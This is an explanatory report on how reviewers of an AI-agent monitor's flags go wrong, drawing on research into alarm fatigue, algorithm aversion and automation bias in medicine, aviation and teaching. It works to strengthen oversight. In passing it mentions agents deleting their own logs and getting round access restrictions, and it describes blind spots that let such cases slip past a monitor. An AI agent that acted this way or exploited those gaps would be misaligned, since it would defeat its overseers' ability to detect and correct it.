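The best field evidence comes from prescribing software, which alerts doctors when, for example, a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. Doctors can usually override these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

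In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own records system with a commercial one. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) reports that alerts which interrupted the prescriber rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders after the change, while prescribers' acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%.

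The old system made it impossible to prescribe the two drugs together, so the 100% is not evidence of trust. Medium-severity alerts give a fairer comparison because prescribers could override them in both systems, and acceptance of those fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Some of the extra overrides were probably sensible, since the new system also warned about many interactions that were less important. But acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs, such as the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, where it went from 31.7% to 17.9%.

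The increase in false or trivial alerts was only part of the problem, and Wright and colleagues think differences in workflow probably mattered most. The new system showed its alerts at the end of the ordering process, when a prescriber had already done most of the work, and let the prescriber override a whole batch with one click. It also interrupted for every interaction, whereas the old system had interrupted only for the more serious ones. Graded alarms of that kind are a possible remedy.

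Nine months after the change, the hospital stopped showing the least severe interaction alerts by default. This halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues suggest that users may not readily regain lost trust. Another possible explanation is that prescribers' total alerts, including warnings about allergies and doses, fell only from 35 to about 28 per 100 orders. A developer who removes one source of false alarms should therefore look at the reviewer's whole queue before concluding that the number of alarms makes no difference.

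Analysts in security operations centres, who review alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, do work that is closer to reviewing AI flags. Axelsson's point about rare attacks applies directly to them. An alarm can also be technically correct but require no action, for example when colleagues are testing the defences. OpenAI's reviewers face the same difficulty when staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Someone who has seen many such cases may start to dismiss real misbehaviour as another test. Hospital data are more useful for measuring this kind of mistake, because researchers can judge past overrides from patients' charts, whereas an attack that an analyst dismissed may never be discovered.

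### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in air traffic control, where software alerts a controller when two aircraft appear to be heading too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, they examined aircraft tracks around 495 such alerts, of which 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that drew no response, but the study found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding late.

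This is partly because controllers do not depend on the alert. They watch the traffic themselves, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. When it did sound, they could compare it with what they already knew about the situation. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people rarely ignore alarms they can easily check. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers complied less with the alerts and relied more on the system to warn them. A reviewer who first learns of a case from a flag, and then has to reconstruct hours of an agent's work, is closer to that situation than to ordinary air traffic control.

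More than half of the alerts were also correct, and the false share ranged only from 28% to 58% across facilities. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives the number of facilities as five. Comparing five facilities over that range provides little evidence about what happens when 99% of alerts are false. Some controllers do work under such conditions. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace were false. About 0.6% of those alerts were correct, close to the 0.89% for unfiltered flags in the worked example. The 2009 result is good evidence that frequent false alarms need not produce a cry-wolf effect, but it only weakly supports expecting reviewers of AI flags to avoid one.

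### Telling justified dismissals from errors

Dismissing most flags can be the right policy, as it was for unread, unfiltered flags in the worked example. Doctors also often have good reasons to override a drug-interaction alert, such as when the patient has already tolerated the drug combination. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed a random sample of 496 overrides from the 62 primary care providers who overrode these alerts most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

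An average across all alerts can hide errors on the most important ones. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied over 16,000 interaction alerts and judged 45% of the overrides appropriate. But clinicians overrode 87% of the high-priority alerts, and only 0.5% of those overrides were appropriate. If clinicians had weighed each alert on its merits, they would have accepted far more of the high-priority ones.

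Whether a reviewer was right to dismiss a flag has to be judged independently of that reviewer. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route air traffic control were unnecessary. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it may include true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

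The same circularity can make a team of AI reviewers steadily worse, because each wrong dismissal lowers the recorded share of correct flags and makes the next dismissal look more reasonable. Suppose they wrongly dismiss half of the sound flags among the 57 that pass the filter. Their records will show about 3.6 correct flags, or 6%, when the true figure is 13%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, an unread flag is worth escalating when its chance of being correct is above 9%. Reviewers who relied on their records would therefore dismiss unread flags that they should escalate.

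### Signs in the review records

A high dismissal rate shows little unless it is broken down by type of flag. Reviewers who are using the monitor's information should dismiss fewer flags of the types that are more often correct or more serious. After the change of system in Boston, prescribers accepted nearly the same share of the most severe alerts (8.4%) as of the medium ones (7.5%). An AI developer can make the same comparison between high-scoring and low-scoring flags, or between serious and minor misbehaviour.

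Long runs of dismissals are worth checking. If 13% of filtered flags are correct, the chance that 30 in a row are all false alarms is under 2%. A reviewer who dismisses 30 in a row has therefore probably dismissed a sound flag, unless the 13% estimate is out of date. That estimate must come from independent checks.

Probability matching is harder to spot, because a reviewer who escalates 13% of flags may be choosing exactly the right ones. To check, a second reviewer has to read a random sample of the dismissed flags without knowing the first reviewer's decision. If harmful cases are about as common among the dismissed flags as among the escalated ones, the first reviewer is choosing no better than chance.

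Records of how reviewers reached their decisions can show where to look first. Closing flags in batches, or without opening the transcript, suggests that a reviewer has stopped judging cases one by one. Missing reasons may suggest the same. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that about 95% of alerts at two Saudi hospitals were overridden, many with no reason recorded. A very quick dismissal may mean that nobody read the case. Growing delays before anyone acts on a flag can also be a warning, since Dixon and colleagues' students responded more slowly after false alarms.

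The timing of wrong dismissals can help identify their cause. If they increase on busy days, the reviewer is probably overloaded. If they increase with the number of similar flags the reviewer has already seen, repetition is the more likely cause. If they cluster late in a shift, the length of the shift may be the cause.

Escalations need checking too, because some amount to dismissals. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes physicians who changed an order after an alert and then re-entered the same prescription, which counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours. The equivalent in AI monitoring is a flag that a reviewer escalates to colleagues, who close it without investigating.

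## When reviewers reject a monitor after seeing it err

A reviewer with a short queue and plenty of time may still stop trusting flags after seeing the monitor make mistakes. They may then rely on their own reading, even where following the monitor would give better results. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it also appears in tasks without alarms. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, which differs from reviewing flags in several important ways.

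### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

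A later experiment repeated this with 1,036 people online, who ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data, gives the share of each group that bet on the model:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 54% |
| Only their own results | 60% |
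| Only the model's results | 44% |
| Both | 42% |

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

Participants seem to have judged the model and the person by different standards. Seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, whereas seeing a person's larger errors lowered their confidence in the person in only one. Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. The control group in the airline experiment expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6 exactly right.

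### When people prefer the algorithm

The control group's 54% shows that people did not dislike the model from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithms. They measured how far a piece of advice moves someone's estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who moved from 143 pounds to 153, halfway to the advice, would have given it a weight of 0.5. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier guesses.

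The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* also failed to replicate a general preference for human advice. But people can prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on 314 earlier estimates. Participants gave its advice a weight of only 0.34, although adopting it outright would have been more accurate.

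### What else decides the direction

People are more reluctant to follow an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues had people choose, before seeing any results, whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. According to *Not So Averse After All*, the traditional test of algorithm aversion also asks people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's.

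Expertise has a similar effect. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on several estimates, including forecasts of political events. The professionals gave less weight than the public to advice from both people and algorithms, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This looks more like a reluctance to take advice than a dislike of algorithms, but either would lead expert reviewers to give less weight to a monitor's flags.

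Whether people prefer AI to a human also depends on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 people. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual, and otherwise they preferred a human. A reviewer may accept that a monitor is better at searching millions of lines for a suspicious command, but think that only a person can judge whether a particular employee would have approved it.

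The reluctance is small when averaged over many tasks. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think the effect depends strongly on context, changes quickly, and is often a product of the research method. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people evaluated answers labelled as coming from a human or an algorithm. Irlenbusch (2026) surveys economic experiments in *Human Trust in AI* and also rejects any simple account of aversion or appreciation.

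The findings on how people respond to errors they have seen, and on how they use their own judgement, are the most useful for reviewers of AI flags, because reviewers see the monitor's errors every day and can rely on their own judgement instead. The averages for consumers are much less informative about reviewers.

### From forecasts to flags

In the forecasting experiments the model was better than the participants, so rejecting it was usually a mistake. But a reviewer who rejects a monitor's flag is often right, because about 50 of the 57 filtered flags in the worked example are false alarms, and people read the transcripts to find these false alarms. Human judgement can also correct an algorithm's faults. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate.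 Their decisions reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

Aversion is easier to see when the transcript points neither way. A filtered flag then still has a 13% chance of being correct, well above the 2% cutoff, so the reviewer should escalate it. A reviewer who no longer trusts the monitor will close the case unless the transcript alone proves the misbehaviour.

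Reviewers are probably more likely to reject a monitor after seeing it err if they have the transcript, because they can form their own opinion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the West Point military academy and members of the public identified aircraft with a decision aid. Even in easier rounds, where they could check the answer against a guide, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The West Point group showed automation bias, the opposite error of letting the aid replace their own checking, in only 3.9%. However, the study counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, and some people may have just misread the picture. In Manzey and colleagues' study, students could check an alarm and be certain of the answer, and they hardly ever ignored one. Aversion should therefore be less likely when the transcript settles the question than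 when it is ambiguous.

Reviewers seldom learn whether a case was really harmful. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more willingly when they do not see the errors, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a transcript will usually conclude that the monitor erred, whether or not it did. Reviewers' own mistakes stay hidden, so they have even less reason to doubt themselves than participants in the forecasting experiments, most of whom kept their confidence in themselves after seeing how wrong their own forecasts had been.

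The lack of feedback also removes a possible way to reduce this aversion. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* reports that people who practised on similar tasks, with payment and regular feedback, learned the limits of their own ability and used an algorithm more. *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* describes the experiment behind this finding, in which participants predicted across 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants could learn from the market whether each prediction was right, but reviewers have no comparable way to check most flags.

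Nearly all the errors that reviewers see are false alarms. In the worked example, a reviewer sees about 50 of them and none of the 2.8 harmful cases that the monitor or the filter let through. The monitor is right about 99% of the transcripts it examines, but seven in eight of the flags the reviewer sees are false alarms. People rely more on systems they have heard or seen to be accurate, according to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), so a monitor like this one will make a poor impression even when every flag is worth reading. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that people lose trust in algorithms quickly after a mistake, regardless of its severity, so minor errors may do as much damage as serious ones. Because reviewers don't see the misses, any aversion is likely to reduce their trust in the monitor's flags but not their trust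 that unflagged transcripts are safe.

A new false alarm should lower a reviewer's trust very little. Suppose that 7 of the last 57 filtered flags were correct, or 12.3%. After one more false alarm, the share falls to 7 in 58, or 12.1%. It would fall below the 2% cutoff only after almost 300 false alarms in a row, though a much shorter run would be a reason to check whether the monitor or the traffic had changed. A reviewer who expects most flags to be correct will take the first day's queue as proof that the monitor is broken. Telling new reviewers the expected share of correct flags may prevent some of that disappointment.

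A false alarm can justify a larger loss of trust if it reveals a recurring cause. If the monitor flagged an authorised action because it cannot see the conversation in which an employee gave permission, the reviewer has reason to discount other flags that depend on the same missing information. The reviewer would be wrong to extend that doubt to a flag about an agent deleting its own logs.

Finally, reviewers usually cannot choose to work without the monitor, whereas the forecasting experiments measured aversion by offering that choice. Reviewers can still dismiss flags one at a time, so requiring them to use the monitor hides their aversion more than it prevents it. The requirement may also cause resentment, as the follow-up experiments on adjustable forecasts suggest.

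### Letting reviewers adjust the severity score

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal issue 2018) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose to use the model rose from 32% when they could not change its forecasts to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

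A second experiment varied the size of the permitted change. Of the people who could not alter the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could move a forecast by 10 or by 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could move it by only 2. People wanted some control, but the amount did not seem to matter much to them. Permission to adjust also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts, so the effect was not specific to algorithms.

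The third experiment shows what adjustment costs. In its first round the researchers assigned each person a method. People who used the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than people who could adjust them freely, and those with a 10-percentile limit came in between, not clearly different from either. Participants then chose a method for a second round:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
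|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own groups in this table, so differences between the people may explain part of the differences in error. But the researchers also controlled which kind of adjustment people were offered, and those offered the limited kind did better than those offered the unlimited kind.

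Having to use the model unchanged in the first round made people less satisfied. Only 12% of them chose to use it unchanged in the second round, compared with 30% of people who had been able to adjust it. If a developer requires reviewers to accept a monitor's severity scores, the reviewers might therefore be less willing to use the scores later, when they have a choice.

Letting reviewers adjust the monitor's scores slightly would probably make them happier with the scores, but it is less likely to improve accuracy as it did in the experiments. That improvement came mostly from people who would otherwise have ignored the model, whereas reviewers receive the monitor's flags whatever they think of it.

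The harm could also be greater, because reviewers see only the cases above the threshold. With the threshold at 0.6 and a permitted change of 0.1, a reviewer can lower a score of 0.65 and cancel the flag, but nobody can raise a score of 0.55, because that case never reached a reviewer. Adjustment can therefore remove correct flags without being able to recover misses. Suppose 20 of the 57 filtered flags score between 0.6 and 0.7, and one of the 20 is harmful. If reviewers lower all 20 and the team drops them, it avoids 19 needless escalations and misses one harmful case. If a needless escalation does harm C and a miss does 50 times as much, the team avoids 19C of harm and causes 50C.

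A tight limit also fails when the reviewer has important information that the monitor lacks. If the reviewer knows that the employee authorised the download, it may be right to lower a score of 0.8 to 0.1, but a limit of 0.1 on adjustments would prevent that. Dietvorst and colleagues give the same warning about forecasters who have information the model lacks.

A cautious version would let reviewers slightly adjust the order in which the team handles cases, but these adjustments could not cancel a flag. To dismiss a case, the reviewer would have to make a separate decision and give a reason, such as proof of authorisation. The system should keep the original score so the team can later check whether the adjustments moved harmful cases up or down the queue. Since the experiments concerned test scores, not flags, a developer should try this on a small scale first.

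### Telling aversion from alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue and aversion to the monitor both lead reviewers to dismiss too many alarms, but fatigue tends to build up with the number of alarms, while aversion should follow errors the reviewer has seen. If several reviewers share a queue, the team can compare those who handled a conspicuous false alarm with those who did not. If only the first group starts escalating less, and the workload has not changed, that suggests aversion.

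An averse reviewer, unlike a tired one, may read the transcript carefully and still dismiss nearly every inconclusive case, so long reading times do not rule out aversion. A reviewer who comes to doubt only the kind of flag the monitor got wrong may be learning soundly from the error, but doubting unrelated kinds as well is harder to justify.

Comparing how reviewers treat a monitor's flags and a colleague's reports gives a more direct test. An exhausted reviewer is likely to neglect both equally, but one who is averse to the monitor will take the colleague more seriously. When a colleague and the monitor have independently picked out the same case, a team can truthfully attribute it to either, much as Logg and colleagues did with their averaged guesses. If reviewers escalate such cases more often when the colleague is named as the source, they are discounting the monitor.

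A team can also offer reviewers a free hour to spend on either the monitor's next filtered flags or transcripts they find themselves. Looking for harmful cases the monitor missed is a good reason to choose their own transcripts. But a reviewer who chooses them expecting to find more harmful cases than in the flags has probably lost too much faith in the monitor. In the worked example, about one in eight filtered flags is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 transcripts picked at random.

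## When reviewers follow a wrong verdict or miss what the monitor missed

Reviewers can also trust a monitor too much and let its output replace their own checking. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as escalating an authorised action because the monitor's summary calls it a breach. An omission error is missing a problem because the monitor did not flag it. Researchers also use the term complacency for checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants.

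### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several things to do at once and manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. Someone who checks a reliable system nearly always finds that it was right, so the next check looks like a waste of time. They shift their attention to tasks that visibly suffer from neglect, since neglecting the reliable system does no harm until it fails.

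Reading fewer unflagged transcripts is partly sensible, since almost all of them are harmless. However, reviewers get few signs that they have cut back too far. People change their behaviour more after noticing a failure than after a run of correct outputs, but a reviewer who never opens an unflagged transcript will not notice what the monitor missed.

People make commission errors for different reasons. Some skip the other available information or check only part of it. Others read it, see that it contradicts the system, and discount it. Others look at the contradiction without taking it in. A log of which files a reviewer opened would identify only the people who skipped files.

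### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students in a flight simulation with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, they were supposed to press a button in response to 100 events on the gauges or the map.

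Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 (82%) | 83.0 (94%) |
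| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.8 (97%) | 3.6 (59%) |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | about 6 (100%, implied by the totals) | 2.1 (35%) |

The omission rate was 41% with the aid and 3% without it. The commission rate was 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84. The published abstract reports that students without the aid did better, which is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

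The aid gave its users about 11 extra correct responses and lost them about 6. It was worth having unless a mistake on the events it got wrong was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. A developer should make the same comparison for a monitor, because the harmful cases it misses may be among the worst.

On average, the students thought the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Telling reviewers that a monitor makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them following its wrong verdicts. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, although this is only a correlation.

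In another experiment in Skitka's report, people working in pairs did no better than those working alone. The experiment had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with the co-pilot sharing responsibility for watching the instruments. Overall, participants missed 31% of the events the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong instructions. If two AI reviewers start from the monitor's summary, a team should not assume that the second will catch what the first overlooked.

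These results seem to conflict with those of Manzey and colleagues, whose participants checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false. The most likely explanation is that checking was often useful in that experiment, while Skitka's aid was right 94% of the time and checking it seldom changed anything. If so, reviewers of AI agents will be fairly critical of flags, most of which are wrong, and much less critical when a monitor labels a case harmless or doesn't flag it, because the monitor is nearly always right in those cases.

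Professional pilots are susceptible too. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights that allowed both kinds of error and included a false warning of an engine fire. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer might similarly justify a decision in writing by citing a line of the transcript that doesn't exist.

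### Radiologists and unmarked cancers

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine. It is a close parallel to an AI monitor, because the radiologist has the whole image and can find a cancer that the software has not marked. In the experiments in *The message matters*, people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly. When it failed to mark a cancer, or marked the wrong part of the image, people missed more than they did without the software. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues found this pattern among professional mammogram readers, who did worse with the software than without it, mostly on cancers that it had not marked correctly.

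An AI reviewer who opens a flagged transcript is in the same position. Suppose the monitor flags step 40, where the agent tried an unauthorised address, but not step 212, where it deleted a log. A reviewer who might have read the whole transcript without the flag is now likely to go to step 40, decide whether that action was authorised, and close the case.

Commission errors are also common in medicine. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automation bias, mostly on software that advises clinicians. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they found that wrong advice leads to commission errors, and that the effect depends on how the software presents the advice and how much effort verifying it takes.

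*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that measured how often radiologists of differing experience follow wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

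| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so routine results would not have shown which radiologists could work without the aid. Experience helped a good deal, but more than half of the most experienced group's ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages do not carry over directly to real products or to AI monitors, because the study used no real AI and a product that gave the wrong rating in 30% of cases might soon lose its users' trust. A more accurate product, however, would give users even less reason to check.

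### Clinicians advised by language models

Language models can give reasons for a wrong answer, which the older systems mostly could not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

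Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

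Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, compared physicians' answers with and without advice from a language model. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw the model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

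In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one citation supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. But automated investigations of AI agents could mislead reviewers in the same way, because they quote the transcript. An investigator that wrongly clears an agent may quote a real sentence in which an employee authorised something else.

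The same physicians also underused good advice. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 64% of cases and kept their own wrong answer in most of the others. So one group can rely on the same system both too much and too little. Measuring only how often reviewers agree with a monitor would hide both problems.

People who reject an AI's advice more often are not always better at judging when to reject it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded 499 cases in which a clinician's first diagnosis from an ear image differed from an AI system's. Professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 66% of these cases and senior residents in 84%. When clinicians switched, they were correct 96% of the time. When professors did not switch, they were correct only 42% of the time, about the same as the senior residents (47%).

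### Harsh marks from an AI

Most of these experiments do not show whether people defer to a wrong verdict because it comes from a machine or because somebody has already given one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two. They sent 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, and randomly told each one that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark.

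The teachers' own marks ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark when a harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for other differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

The label explains only a small part of the error. The suggested mark was wrong by 3 points, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still corrected only about half of that, so most of the harm probably came from seeing a mark at all. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier medical experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice, some of it labelled as AI advice. Wrong advice did similar harm under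 either label.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, so they let a strict AI mark stand and reject a lenient one. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the effect, because they asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when it marked harshly. The effect appeared among teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

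Most of the teachers said they did not want to use AI for marking, but "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A team therefore cannot rule out automation bias by asking its reviewers whether they trust the monitor.

A monitor's flag resembles a harsh mark because it accuses an agent of something, and a wrong all-clear resembles a lenient one. If the result carried over, reviewers would be more likely to accept a false flag from a monitor than from a colleague, but would treat all-clears from the two alike. However, each teacher judged only one piece of work, while people who review AI behaviour see false flags every day. That experience probably matters more than a general impression that a strict machine is competent.

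### When people caught the fault

People sometimes catch a machine's errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers who use Allegheny County's child-welfare risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Call workers often overrode these scores and followed them less often than correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

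The workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records, neither of which depended on the faulty score. But accurate information alone is not enough, because Skitka's students had accurate gauges and the Greek teachers had a list of correct answers. The call workers probably differed because they had to gather the other information to do their job, so they did not need to make a separate decision to check the score. By the time they saw a surprising score, they had already formed a view of the family that it did not fit.

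Gaube and colleagues write that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. The hotline met all three conditions fairly well. An AI reviewer is usually in a weaker position. The summary comes from the monitoring system, the transcript may leave out the conversation in which an employee gave permission, and the reviewer has no prior knowledge of the agent's work. Someone who knows the project is more likely to notice that a verdict makes no sense, so an unsure reviewer should ask that person what the agent was supposed to do before asking whether the monitor's account looks right.

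Other studies of professionals found too little reliance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a language model raised red alerts when a clinician's notes seemed to contain something wrong or harmful. An expert panel rated 92% of 1,000 such outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%.

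The red alerts resemble an AI monitor's flags more than Dratsch's suggested ratings do, because they interrupt somebody with extra work, whereas accepting a suggested rating saves the radiologist work. This may partly explain why people ignore valid alarms and accept wrong suggestions. A reviewer who agrees with an AI monitor's flag has to write a report and perhaps start an investigation, but one who agrees with an all-clear can close the case. Reviewers therefore have reason to accept an all-clear both because it takes less effort and because the monitor has a good track record.

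### Accepting a false accusation

Suppose the monitor flags an agent for getting round an access restriction, but the transcript shows that an employee told the agent to use the other address. A reviewer who still reports a breach has made a commission error. Escalating an inconclusive case is not a commission error, even if the case proves harmless, because with a cutoff of 2% most of the cases that reviewers rightly escalate will be harmless.

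When a reviewer follows a false alarm, the immediate harm is usually modest, because colleagues spend time on a harmless case and may then discover the mistake. If they also accept the monitor's account, staff may tighten security controls that were working, or train later models not to do something that an employee had asked for.

Confirming false accusations also distorts the records. In the worked example, about 7 of the 57 filtered flags are correct. If reviewers confirm those 7 along with 10 of the 50 false alarms, they will record 17 correct flags, or 30%, when the true figure is 13%. The monitor then looks more than twice as accurate as it is, which gives the next reviewer a reason to check less.

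### Accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict

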